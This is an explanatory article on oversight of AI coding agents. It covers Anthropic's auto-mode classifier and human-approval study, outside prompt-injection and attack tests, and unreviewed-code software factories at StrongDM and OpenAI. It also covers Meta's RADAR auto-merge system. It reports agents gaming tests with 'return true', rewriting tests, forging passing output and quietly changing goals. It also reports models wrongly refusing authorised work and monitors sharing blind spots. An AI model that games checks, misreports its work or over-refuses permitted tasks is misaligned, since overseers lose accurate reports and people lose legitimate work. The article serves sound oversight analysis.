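| 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

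The second stage prevents about 810 needless blocks in every 10,000 ordinary actions, but it also makes the classifier miss about ten more of every hundred overeager actions. This deliberate choice favours convenience, and it makes sense if people interrupted too often would otherwise switch off every check.

The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", comes from nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

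Anthropic considered the automatic check a large improvement for people who had been running Claude with no checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who approved every action carefully. The company later studied how well people catch dangerous commands when they approve them one by one.

### The study of 1,053 testers

For the August 2026 study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in a special environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran in either case.

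The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. The published counts are enough to work out how far the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A system that stopped a command if either check rejected it would have caught 943 of the 1,053. Adding the human prompt to the automatic check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

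That gain is smaller than expected from the testers' catch rate. They caught six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, but would have caught about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's. Like AI reviewers built on the same model, the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same things.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because even at the start testers approved about five out of every six dangerous commands. Some presumably didn't understand what they were approving, and others may never have read the prompts.

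Anthropic, which benefits when customers let its agent run for longer, commissioned and published the study. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose from a bad command, so engineers on their own projects would probably read more closely. But the gap would remain even after a large correction. If those engineers were four times as likely as the testers to catch a bad command, they would still catch only 54%.

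People did much better in an independent experiment with a different kind of prompt. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. The seven were milder than the commands in Anthropic's study, and most people allowed one of them, a phone call to confirm a flight, because it seemed so helpful.

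The short sessions, only about eleven minutes long, and the plain-language description in each prompt probably explain much of the difference. Yan also tested a version in which a model approved eight of the actions and sent the other ten, including all seven that went too far, to the participant. That group blocked 53.9%. Yan's main comparisons were with a third design, so the small difference between these two groups is weak evidence, but there is no sign that cutting the prompts from 18 to ten made people more careful.

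### When a person should still review

Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This is consistent with the company's recent finding that human approval catches little. The study measured people approving commands in the middle of other work, whereas the recommendation is for deliberate review of a few actions.

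The rule for when a code review pays for itself also applies here. The figures in this example are invented, except for the 5% catch rate, which is roughly the testers' rate on commands the classifier had missed. Suppose that one action in 100,000 is still harmful after the classifier has checked it. A ten-second glance costs about $0.28 at $100 an hour. If it catches 5% of the remaining harmful actions, it pays for itself only when the possible loss exceeds about $560,000. A full minute of careful reading costs six times as much, but if it catches half of them, it pays for itself when the possible loss exceeds about $330,000. On these assumptions, it seems better to review a few dangerous actions properly than to glance at all of them.

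Some of Anthropic's customers already work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a cloud engineer at Gusto, a small-business technology company, who leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode for all his coding, but when Claude reviews colleagues' pull requests for him, he switches back and reads each review before it goes out. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so their examples don't show how common the practice is.

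### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, appeared without an explicit request in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions.

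These percentages describe only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of each mode's sessions the safety systems flagged. If both modes had the same number of sessions, but the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 in auto mode, the flagged sessions with serious harm would number 63 in manual mode and 72 in auto mode, reversing the ranking. The published figures don't show whether such an imbalance exists.

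Users also chose their own mode. If others, like the engineer at Gusto, switch to manual approval for production work, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, however good the review is. The figures are consistent with auto mode being safer, but the tester study is better evidence because it compared both checks on the same commands.

### Tests by outsiders

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had kept some attacks back for a second round. The strengthened classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The attacks were much more malicious than ordinary agent behaviour, so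 the 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use.

A second company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt-injection attempts, and none succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. The classifier accounts for little of this result, because an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against recent Claude models with permission checks switched off. OpenAI's own automatic reviewer made a large difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the share of attempts that succeeded from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%.

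Anthropic paid for both of those tests. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode without the company's involvement, on 682 tasks designed to tempt an agent into harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step, a reduction of only a quarter. The comparison is rough because the researchers used a different developer's model as the classifier and ran the tasks without approval in different agent software. They were also presenting their own system, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and then judges its effects. With that system, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks.

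Automatic checks can also refuse too much. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether leading models from several developers correctly decide when to let an agent proceed. The models made 471 errors by refusing authorised work and 15 by allowing something unsafe. Many of the worst errors came in cases where the evidence showed that a real risk had already been resolved. Auto mode's 0.4% rate of wrongful blocks is not directly comparable because it comes from ordinary work, where few actions resemble dangerous ones.

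Willison wrote in March that he was unconvinced by protections like this, which rely on AI to defend against prompt injection, because they are non-deterministic, so the same input can get a different answer on another try. He wants coding agents to run in a robust sandbox by default. Claude Code users can use its sandbox and auto mode together.

### Who gets the automatic check by default

In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code on its individual and Team plans and left it optional for Enterprise customers. According to Anthropic's current documentation, new interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan, including Enterprise, and through every cloud provider. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the software on 12 November, describes the same default.

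Administrators can turn auto mode off for their whole organisation. Sessions still start with manual approval if the organisation uses Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, or if a program starts the session with no person present. Unattended sessions refuse any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged for it in advance.

Whoever writes the default rules now decides much of what agents may do. One default rule stops Claude from merging a pull request that no human has approved. In March, the defaults also blocked pushing code directly to a project's main branch, which adds it to the shared code without a pull request, but the current documentation lists such pushes as allowed. A team that wants a person to decide on every merge therefore needs a block on the server, like Grazier's.

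OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review, released in April 2026. In this mode, however, the agent works freely inside a sandbox, and a second agent reviews only requests to go outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted a person for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way, and after the other three it stopped to ask a person.

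In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests, compared with the 97% that Claude Code's users approve. It also refused 90.3% of invented overeager actions, and this refusal rate is the evidence that it can tell requests apart. Trębacz and colleagues say the mode doesn't guarantee security or protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the mode interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews.

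Cursor made its automatic reviewer the default for new users in June. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a classifier that is lenient when little is at stake and stricter as the stakes rise. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it can open the project's files before it decides.

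### Supervision or complacency

Experienced users were already approving fewer actions by hand before these modes existed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published a month before auto mode's release, covers Claude Code users who signed up after September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work between a request and the next stop).

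Anthropic interprets this as a better way to supervise. New users approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In the company's view, good supervision depends on being able to intervene at the right moment, and it argues that regulators shouldn't require human approval of every action. The tester study, published six months later, supports that argument because it found that such approval caught very little.

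People may keep approving an agent's actions because they have got used to it and stopped checking. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving rather than from growing trust. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening.

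The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of supervision than it looks. A user who approves each step can refuse an action at the prompt, while one who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt the agent, so some interruptions may just replace refusals. Turns may also last longer without approval prompts, which leaves more time to interrupt each one. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway.

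The most common reason for interrupting Claude, at 32%, was to give it missing technical context or a correction, followed at 17% by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons that Anthropic lists. Experienced users seem to be paying attention, but mainly to whether the work is going well. They could be good at that and still miss a command that destroys data, particularly since such a command may take effect before anyone can interrupt.

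Each reading could also be true of some users. The averages don't distinguish users who watch every session closely from those who have stopped looking, and people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session. A better test would repeat the tester study with experienced users on their own projects, let the agent appear to start something dangerous, and measure how many users stop it in time.

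## Software factories where no person reads the code

Some teams have replaced permission prompts with an automatic check and also stopped having a colleague read every pull request before it merges. They run software factories, pipelines in which agents turn specifications into working software with little or no human work on the code. After StrongDM's AI team described its factory in February 2026, Willison (2026) asked in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* how anyone can prove that software works if agents write both the software and its tests. He thinks this may be the most consequential question in software development.

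### From Bemer's paper to the dark factory

The idea of a software factory is much older than coding agents. *Software Factories, Light and Dark* (Osmani, 2026) traces it to computer scientist Bob Bemer's 1968 paper "The economics of program production". The hope was that companies could produce software by a repeatable, measurable process, as a car plant makes parts, and depend less on the craft of individual programmers. Osmani writes that this mostly failed, partly because ideas are hard to mass-produce. A car plant makes the same door thousands of times, but copying a finished program costs almost nothing, so programmers spend their time on things nobody has made before.

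The unlit robot plants that gave the dark factory its name are more recent. FANUC, a Japanese robot maker, has run them since 2001, and the electronics company Xiaomi opened a heavily automated one in 2024. In a dark software factory, only machines check the code before it ships. Not every software factory is dark. *Designing Software for Software Factories* counts the organisation around the AI system as part of the factory, and people review code in Osmani's own factory.

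### How StrongDM's factory works

StrongDM sells software that controls who can reach a company's servers and other systems. Justin McCarthy, Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan founded its AI team in July 2025. When Willison visited that October, the three were already demonstrating a working factory. The software they were building managed users' permissions across several connected services. Willison writes that security software is the last thing he would expect anyone to build from unreviewed AI code.

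Nobody on the team may write or review code, so work starts from what StrongDM's *The Principles* calls a seed, which can be a full specification, a few sentences, a screenshot or an existing codebase. Agents write code from the seed, run it in conditions close to real use, and revise it based on the results. People decide which situations the software has to handle.

The agents made little progress until the team added tests, and then the agents began to cheat. McCarthy's example is code consisting only of "return true", which passes a narrow test without doing the work. In the online shop, if the only test checks that the checkout accepts a valid discount code with a space after it, an agent can pass by making the checkout accept anything a customer types. An agent can also rewrite the tests if they are stored with the code.

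The team therefore switched to scenarios. A scenario is a user's story from beginning to end, such as "A customer pastes a discount code from an email, with a space after it, and pays the reduced price." StrongDM often keeps its scenarios outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't see them, and uses a model to judge the results. Willison compares this to hiring an outside team of testers, which is an expensive but very effective way to find faults.

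Much of StrongDM's software has AI inside it and can behave differently each time it runs, so a single pass or fail says little. The team instead measures what it calls satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that probably satisfy the user / all observed runs

If the team runs each of 20 scenarios 50 times and the model judges 950 of the 1,000 runs satisfactory, satisfaction is 95%. That could mean that every scenario fails one time in twenty, or that 19 scenarios always work and one never does. If the one that never works is "A former employee can no longer log in", the product is useless as security software despite its score. A team therefore needs a separate score for each scenario, and some scenarios should never fail. Tessl's *Dark Factory*, an overview by a company that sells tools for coding agents, quotes Willison saying that for security-grade software "97% effectiveness is a failing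 grade".

Many scenarios involve services that other companies run. StrongDM had agents build simulated copies, which it calls digital twins, of six of these services: the login service Okta, the task tracker Jira, Slack, and Google's Docs, Drive and Sheets. As Willison understood it, the agents read a service's public documentation for programmers and wrote a program that responds the same way. Taylor later explained that the team aimed for full compatibility with each service's most popular client libraries, the ready-made code that programmers use to connect to it. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team then compares each copy with the live service until it stops finding differences in behaviour.

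With the copies, the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour without paying for each request or reaching the services' usage limits. It can also repeat a failure under identical conditions and test failures that would be dangerous on the real service, such as Okta going down halfway through removing someone's access. Willison saw a simulated Slack where invented employees introduced themselves and would soon need access to various systems.

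The copies also partly answer Willison's question, because StrongDM's agents didn't write the live services or the client libraries. Comparing a copy with Okta can reveal a mistake in the copy even if every agent involved has misunderstood Okta. But the comparison covers only the behaviour that someone thought to compare, and Okta may change the next day.

McCarthy says a software factory has room for improvement if its team hasn't spent at least $1,000 per engineer that day on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Willison calculates that this comes to about $20,000 a month per engineer and says the methods would interest him far less at that price. At $100 an hour, an engineer costs $800 for an eight-hour day, so the team would have to get at least 2.25 times as much work from each engineer to cover the extra spending. The same $1,000 would pay an engineer to read code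 for ten hours, or 5,000 lines at 500 lines an hour.

### What hidden scenarios can and cannot catch

An agent that can see a test can write code that passes only that test. If the visible test uses the discount code "SAVE10" with a space after it, the agent could add a special rule for "SAVE10" and leave every other discount code broken. If a hidden scenario might use any of the shop's discount codes, the easiest way to pass is to fix the bug for all of them. Machine-learning researchers similarly hold back part of their data to check whether a model has learned a general pattern or only memorised its examples.

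The protection weakens as the team reuses the scenarios. StrongDM keeps the loop running until the hidden scenarios pass and stay passing, so the test results still steer the agents. Even an agent that learns only whether it passed can keep trying until it gets lucky. If each wrong version of the code has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 wrong versions will pass. Detailed error messages would make guessing easier. A team can protect itself by keeping a few scenarios out of the loop, using them once on the finished software and then replacing them.

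Even well-hidden scenarios miss some faults. Like the tests in the earlier example, a scenario about discount codes would miss a checkout that logs card numbers. If the person who wrote the specification forgot that a customer might return half an order, the scenarios probably leave that out too. Scenarios also test software from the outside, so tidy code can get the same score as tangled code that the next change will break.

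A measure can also stop being useful once it becomes a target, which economists call Goodhart's law. Stanford Law School applies this to satisfaction. The agents are trying to score well on a test that stands for what users want, and a subtler trick than "return true" would be harder to notice. Stanford Law School adds that no industry standard defines a sufficient satisfaction score, so a customer who hears that StrongDM's software scored 98% can't tell whether that is good.

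Chauhan (2026), one of the factory's founders, accepts several of these points in *How to Build Your Own Software Factory*. He writes that a factory can fail if the check tests for the wrong thing, if the agent learns to satisfy the check instead of the user, or if a simulated service no longer behaves like the real one. He also warns that an agent may invent a bug so that it has something to fix, or forge the output of a passing test.

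Chauhan's main remedy is to require evidence beyond the agent's own claims. For a bug, the agent has to reproduce the failure before changing any code, then show that the same steps succeed afterwards. If it can't reproduce the failure, it has to be free to stop without changing anything, and it can also pass the question to a person. These rules would work well for the discount code, because the agent can test whether the space causes a rejection. They are less useful for a new feature, which has no earlier failure to reproduce.

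Chauhan's advice is also less strict than the team's February rules. He prefers a factory where obvious changes go through automatically and risky ones wait for a person. The agent delivers its pull request with the plan, the evidence and a note of any remaining doubts, so a developer can judge whether the change does the right thing without reading every line.

### Judges that share a blind spot

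StrongDM's AI judges, like Anthropic's review agents, may all miss the same flaws. Stanford Law School argues that having one person test another's code is useful because the two make different assumptions and mistakes.

A hypothetical example shows how much even a partial overlap in the flaws that AI judges miss matters. Suppose 5% of changes are flawed, and three judges examine every change, each missing 20% of flaws. If their misses are independent, all three miss a given flaw 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), so only 0.04% of all changes are flawed and get through.

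Now suppose that a tenth of flaws are invisible to all three judges, perhaps because they all misread the specification in the same way. Each judge still misses 20% of the other flaws. The share of changes that are flawed and get through is now

0.05 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2³) = 0.00536

or about 0.54%, which is 13 times as many. Adding more judges hardly helps:

| Number of judges | Flaws that get through per 10,000 changes, if misses are independent | The same, if a tenth of flaws are invisible to every judge |
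|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 140 |
| 2 | 20 | 68 |
| 3 | 4 | 54 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 50 |
| 10 | Almost none | 50 |

The comparison is slightly unfair because each judge with a blind spot also misses more flaws overall, 28% instead of 20%. But even if each missed only 20%, 0.51% of changes would be flawed and still pass all three judges, so the shared blind spot causes almost all of the increase.

The team would also have trouble noticing the problem. If it asked a fourth judge of the same kind to recheck the approved changes, that judge would find about three of the 54 remaining flaws, and the team might conclude that it had already found nearly all of them. A person who read a random sample and caught 30% of the flaws would eventually discover the blind spot, but would find only about one flaw for every 590 approved changes they read.

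Adding a different kind of check helps more than adding another good judge. Suppose a fourth check catches half of the invisible flaws and none of the others. It would perform poorly on its own, but it would reduce the 54 flaws to about 29. Adding any number of judges of the original kind would still leave at least 50.

Customers can provide such a check during a staged release. LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor* (2026) describes an engineer who shipped a seemingly routine clean-up that contained a bug. The company's software factory detected the problem and rolled back the change before the vast majority of users saw it. A count of failed requests can expose a bug that every reviewer missed, but only if the bug soon causes visible errors. It would miss a checkout that logs card numbers while otherwise working normally. LaunchDarkly sells tools for controlling releases, so the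 story also advertises its product.

### OpenAI's product with no hand-written code

Five days after StrongDM described its factory, OpenAI published an account of a similar experiment. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that a team began with an empty codebase in late August 2025 and allowed only OpenAI's Codex agent to write code. Five months later, the product had about a million lines of code and hundreds of users inside the company. Three engineers, later seven, had directed Codex through roughly 1,500 pull requests. The team estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long, but it had no hand-written version for comparison.

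OpenAI's team allows human review but doesn't require it. Codex reviews its own change, requests reviews from other agents, and revises the change until they approve it. It often merges the pull request itself. The team could hardly have read all the code, because reading a million lines once at 500 lines an hour takes 2,000 hours. Each of the three original engineers would have had to read for more than six hours every working day.

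The team spent much of its effort on the harness, which is everything around a model that guides and checks its work, including its tools, instructions and tests. Codex can start a separate copy of the product for each change, click through it in a browser and read its logs. For a bug, it can record a video of the failure, write the fix and record a second video of the product working. A person can watch both videos without reading any code. The team also divided the product into fixed layers and set up automatic checks to reject any code that connected the layers in a forbidden way.

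This answers Willison's question less well than StrongDM's approach in one respect. Codex writes the product, the tests, the review comments and the tools that evaluate its work, and Lopopolo describes no scenarios hidden from it. The strongest independent check comes from people who use the product every day and complain when it breaks. The team turns those complaints into requirements and new automatic checks.

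The team also tolerates mistakes. Few checks can block a merge, and when a test fails intermittently, the team often reruns it later instead of holding up the work. Lopopolo reasons that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive" when agents produce far more than people can attend to. That is sensible for an internal product in testing, where a bad merge wastes an hour of colleagues' time. The same policy would be reckless for a payment system, because fast agents make mistakes easier to repair without making the damage less serious.

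Upkeep took more work than expected. Codex copies whatever patterns it finds in the code, including bad ones, and the engineers were spending every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They then wrote their preferences as rules and had agents search for violations in the background. People can check most of the resulting pull requests in under a minute, and these then merge automatically. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know how well such a system's design will last over several years, and warns against expecting the same results in a codebase without similar preparation.

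OpenAI did not present this as its standard way of working. Two months earlier, *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* (Nicholson, 2025) described engineers who use agents heavily while "keeping humans fully accountable for every line that ships". A commentary on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, also titled *Harness Engineering*, calls the experiment very interesting but argues that a good harness should direct human input to where it matters most and need not aim to eliminate it.

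### Osmani's case for keeping the lights on

The software engineer Addy Osmani makes a similar argument in more detail. In what he calls a light factory, agents still do most of the building, but a person reads the code before it ships wherever a mistake would be serious. People also review the plan before the agent starts, because reading a 200-line plan saves them from searching through 2,000 lines of finished code to find out what the agent decided.

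Osmani's rule is that a team should give agents only as much independence as it can check easily and reliably. Work can go unread if an automatic check runs often, returns a result immediately and is hard to fool. His example comes from Dex Horthy, co-founder of HumanLayer, who described a nightly job that fixes one specific bad habit in the code and opens one small pull request. Osmani thinks people should still review logins, billing, the interfaces that other companies' programs rely on, and decisions that will shape a year or more of work.

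Osmani doubts that better models will remove the need for this. During training, a model can get test results on its code within seconds, but the problems caused by a poor design may take months or years to appear, so it is hard to train a model to avoid them. OpenAI's layer rules partly address this by turning some design principles into checks with immediate results. These checks can catch a forbidden connection between two layers, but they can't detect whether the team chose the wrong layers.

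Horthy's main evidence for his position is a fully automated factory that he ran for about four months with nobody looking at the code. By Osmani's account, it ended in a major failure that people could trace only through painstaking manual debugging. This is one builder's experience, told second-hand, and HumanLayer is among the companies that Osmani names as working on factories for sale. Horthy's rule of thumb is that agents work well for three to ten steps and start to lose track of the task after twenty. That now looks too pessimistic as a general rule, since OpenAI's team regularly saw Codex work on a single task for more than six hours.

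Light factories can slow work down. Osmani (2026), in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, describes a small one that he built to add features to a film app. A simple search feature passed every check the first time and took 7 minutes. A favourites feature took 56 minutes because the checks rejected it twice and a person had to make a decision partway through. The checks caught real problems, including some that Osmani thinks he might have missed if he had asked an agent for the feature in one go. He estimates that checks, retries and human review can make a task take two to four times as long.

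He also warns that a factory can report success when the agent has changed the goal. An agent asked to add GitHub login might find that the login page has room for only three options, remove one that customers use, and change the tests so that they all pass. A person who knew the customers would probably spot the missing option by looking at the page, without reading any code.

### After February 2026

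On 15 January, three weeks before McCarthy's account of the factory appeared, the identity-security company Delinea announced an agreement to buy StrongDM (Delinea, 2026). The sale closed on 5 March (Ordman, 2026). It is not much evidence for or against the factory, since StrongDM had an established business before its AI team existed.

McCarthy now runs a company called Diffusion. His speaker profile on Sched, a conference-scheduling site, links the company to software factories for "high-consequence settings". Diffusion says it helps large companies build factories in which people and AI systems work together, with clear ownership and risk controls. That description emphasizes people more than the February rules did, but it doesn't cover whether people should read the code.

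Other examples are scarce. Tessl says the credible cases are tiny teams and most other claims describe experiments. It describes Spotify as close to a factory, with about 650 pull requests from agents each month and engineers who have reportedly not written code since December 2025. Those figures don't show how many pull requests a person read. According to Osmani, Vercel sorts its factory's runs into four groups and ships only those marked "success". It sends back runs that built the wrong thing, lacked something they needed, or reached a step the factory isn't yet allowed to take.

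The only evidence on defects and upkeep comes from the builders' own accounts. Willison saw a demonstration of StrongDM's factory but did not audit the code. Neither StrongDM's account nor OpenAI's gives a defect rate, and both describe projects less than eight months old. Horthy's factory failed after about four months. The successful ones may have been better built, or they may not have run long enough to fail. Published accounts probably also make factories look better than they are, because a company has little reason to announce that it had to throw away code no one had read.

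Outsiders can examine some of what StrongDM's team has produced. The public repository for Attractor, the coding agent at the centre of the factory, contains three specification files, which readers can give to their own agents, and no code. The team has also released CXDB, a system for storing agents' conversations and results, with about 32,000 lines of code. An independent reviewer could count CXDB's defects and see how hard it is to change, although a storage tool that the team chose to publish may not be typical of its security software.

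*Delinea joins Anthropic project to test identity security* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Delinea has started using Claude Mythos 5.1 to examine its own software for storing and rotating customers' most powerful passwords and keys. That software might not include any code the factory wrote. If it does, the examination will be a stricter test than the factory's own scenarios, because the model will be looking for flaws in the code itself. Even then, one AI system will be checking another's work, and the two may share some blind spots.

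## Automatic approval of low-risk changes at Meta

StrongDM and OpenAI let unread code into new products built by small teams. Meta's system RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) is more limited but operates on a far larger scale. It approves and merges pull requests that seem safe. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how RADAR works and what happened to the first 535,000 changes it reviewed. Everyone who wrote the paper lists Meta as their affiliation.

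Over one year, the average change that a person merged at Meta grew by 105.9% in significant lines of code, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the rise in the number of changes to AI agents. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer now produces about 3.1 times as much code. An engineer who used to spend five hours a week reading colleagues' changes would then need more than fifteen at the same reading speed. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell during the year, though Adams and colleagues don't say by how much, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

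### The Diff Risk Score

RADAR relies on an older tool, the Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident, a severe fault that affects users. Meta built the score for code freezes. The company used to stop merging code at times such as Black Friday, when few engineers are available to fix problems and many people are using its products. At first, release engineers decided what to hold back. Later, experts drew up a list of risky parts of the codebase and froze those. The list needed constant updating and blocked even harmless edits to comments.

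A statistical model then replaced the list. It used about a dozen facts about each change, such as how many files it touched, whether an earlier incident involved the same file, and how many changes its author had already merged. It didn't read the code. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, compared it with language models that read a change's title, test plan and edited lines. They trained these models on past changes, labelled by whether each had caused an incident, and used the probability a model gave to the "incident" label as the risk score.

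The test covered 181,052 changes that one part of Meta completed between July and early October 2023. Of these, 305 caused an incident, or about one in 594. When the best language model flagged the 10% of changes it rated riskiest, it caught 42.3% of those that caused incidents, compared with 27.9% for the older model. In another part of the company, it caught 39.4%.

Only about one in 140 of the changes flagged by the risk score caused an incident. The score is useful for ranking large numbers of changes, but an engineer can't use it to predict that a particular change will fail. A low score doesn't guarantee that a change is safe either, because the lowest-scoring half of the changes still included about 35 of the 305 that caused incidents.

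Meta reports that the score let its engineers merge more than 10,000 changes with "minimal production impact" during a sensitive period in 2024, when a freeze would otherwise have blocked them. The company had 19 uses for the score by then or soon after, including choosing reviewers and deciding which tests to run. RADAR uses the score to help decide whether anyone reviews a change at all.

### From submission to merge

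RADAR first checks who or what wrote the change. Besides employees, Meta has three kinds of automated author. A deterministic codemod is a program that makes the same mechanical edit in many places, such as renaming a function. An AI codemod uses a language model to write each edit, so the results vary. RACER is a coding agent for maintenance work that follows runbooks, which are stored prompts for one type of task, such as deleting unused code, writing tests or moving code to a new framework. At the time of the study, RACER merged about 3,000 changes a week, 59% of them without human revisions.

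Suppose RACER deletes a function that no other code uses. Before looking at the change, RADAR checks the record of the runbook behind it. Over the previous 60 days, that runbook must have caused no incidents and had few reverts and few rejections by human reviewers. It must also have merged a minimum number of changes. A daily cap, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes, prevents one runbook from making too many changes to the codebase.

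Meta permanently blocks some runbooks because they caused incidents or work on sensitive areas. It also blocks any runbook whose name contains certain words, including "test", so that agents can't change the testing system without human review. This guards against agents weakening the tests they have to pass, but filtering by name is crude, since a runbook called "repair flaky checks" might edit the same files.

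RADAR then applies fixed rules about the code itself. It won't approve a change to open-source code, code that needs additional reviews, or code that falls under SOX, the US law on the accuracy of companies' financial reports. If the change passes, RADAR compares its risk score with the limit for that type of author.

An AI reviewer then reads the edited lines. It looks for signs of safety, such as formatting, documentation, new tests or the removal of unused code, and for signs of risk, such as a logic error, a security flaw or a large structural change. If it finds any sign of risk, it sends the change to a person. It can approve the change only if every part fits a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Adams and colleagues don't report how often approvals at that level prove wrong, so a score of 8 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of being right.

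The last stage before merging is a set of deterministic checks. Adams and colleagues give few details, but the checks on employees' changes require acceptable results from the automated builds and tests. RADAR then waits for a set time before merging an automated change, and a person can still reject the change during that time.

RADAR handles employees' changes in two steps. If it verifies a change, the author can merge it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria to decide whether to cancel that review. These require the author to belong to an on-call rotation (engineers who take turns responding to failures) and either to work in an eligible role or to have merged more than ten changes in the past year. Authors can always ask for a human review.

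The discount-code fix would probably go to a person under these rules, since the checkout may feed into the company's accounts.

### Looser limits for proven agents

The risk limits depend on who or what wrote the change:

| Author | Changes the risk score lets through | AI review of each change | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Safest 5% by default | Yes | Eligible role and on-call rotation |
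| RACER, approved runbook with a strong record | Safest 50% | Yes | 60-day record and daily cap |
| RACER, other runbooks | Safest 20% | Yes | 60-day record and daily cap |
| AI codemod | Safest 20% | Yes | Human review of its settings |
| Deterministic codemod | No limit | No | Human approval of the program |

Employees probably face the strictest limit because their work varies more than a runbook's. A runbook does one narrow job repeatedly, so Meta can judge it by its past results. An engineer might fix a spelling mistake in the morning and redesign the login system in the afternoon, so a good record is less informative about the next change.

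A runbook's clean record is weak evidence of low risk if it has merged few changes, and Adams and colleagues don't say how many it must have merged. At the 2023 incident rate, a runbook as risky as the average change would have an 84% chance of merging 100 changes without an incident. It would take about 1,800 changes without an incident to show, with 95% confidence, that a runbook is no riskier than average. RACER merges about 26,000 changes in 60 days across all its runbooks, so at most 14 of them could reach that number in that time.

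Each organisation within Meta can also set its own limits. One organisation has loosened its limit for automated changes so much that the risk score has almost no effect, and relies on the AI reviewer instead.

### What RADAR approved

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, or 62%. At its peak it reviewed about 25,000 a day. Most recently, it approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues don't give the auto-merge rate for all code changes at Meta.

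The total also isn't broken down by author. RACER's 3,000 merged changes a week come to about 430 a day, so if the figures are from the same period, most of RADAR's work probably came from other sources. The source matters because a program that renames a function in 5,000 places could add a lot to the total, but its success wouldn't be evidence that agents' code can safely go unread.

RADAR's verification step passed 26.31% of changes, even though the default limit for employees lets through only the safest 5%. Either many organisations have loosened the default, or the changes that reach this step are already much safer than average.

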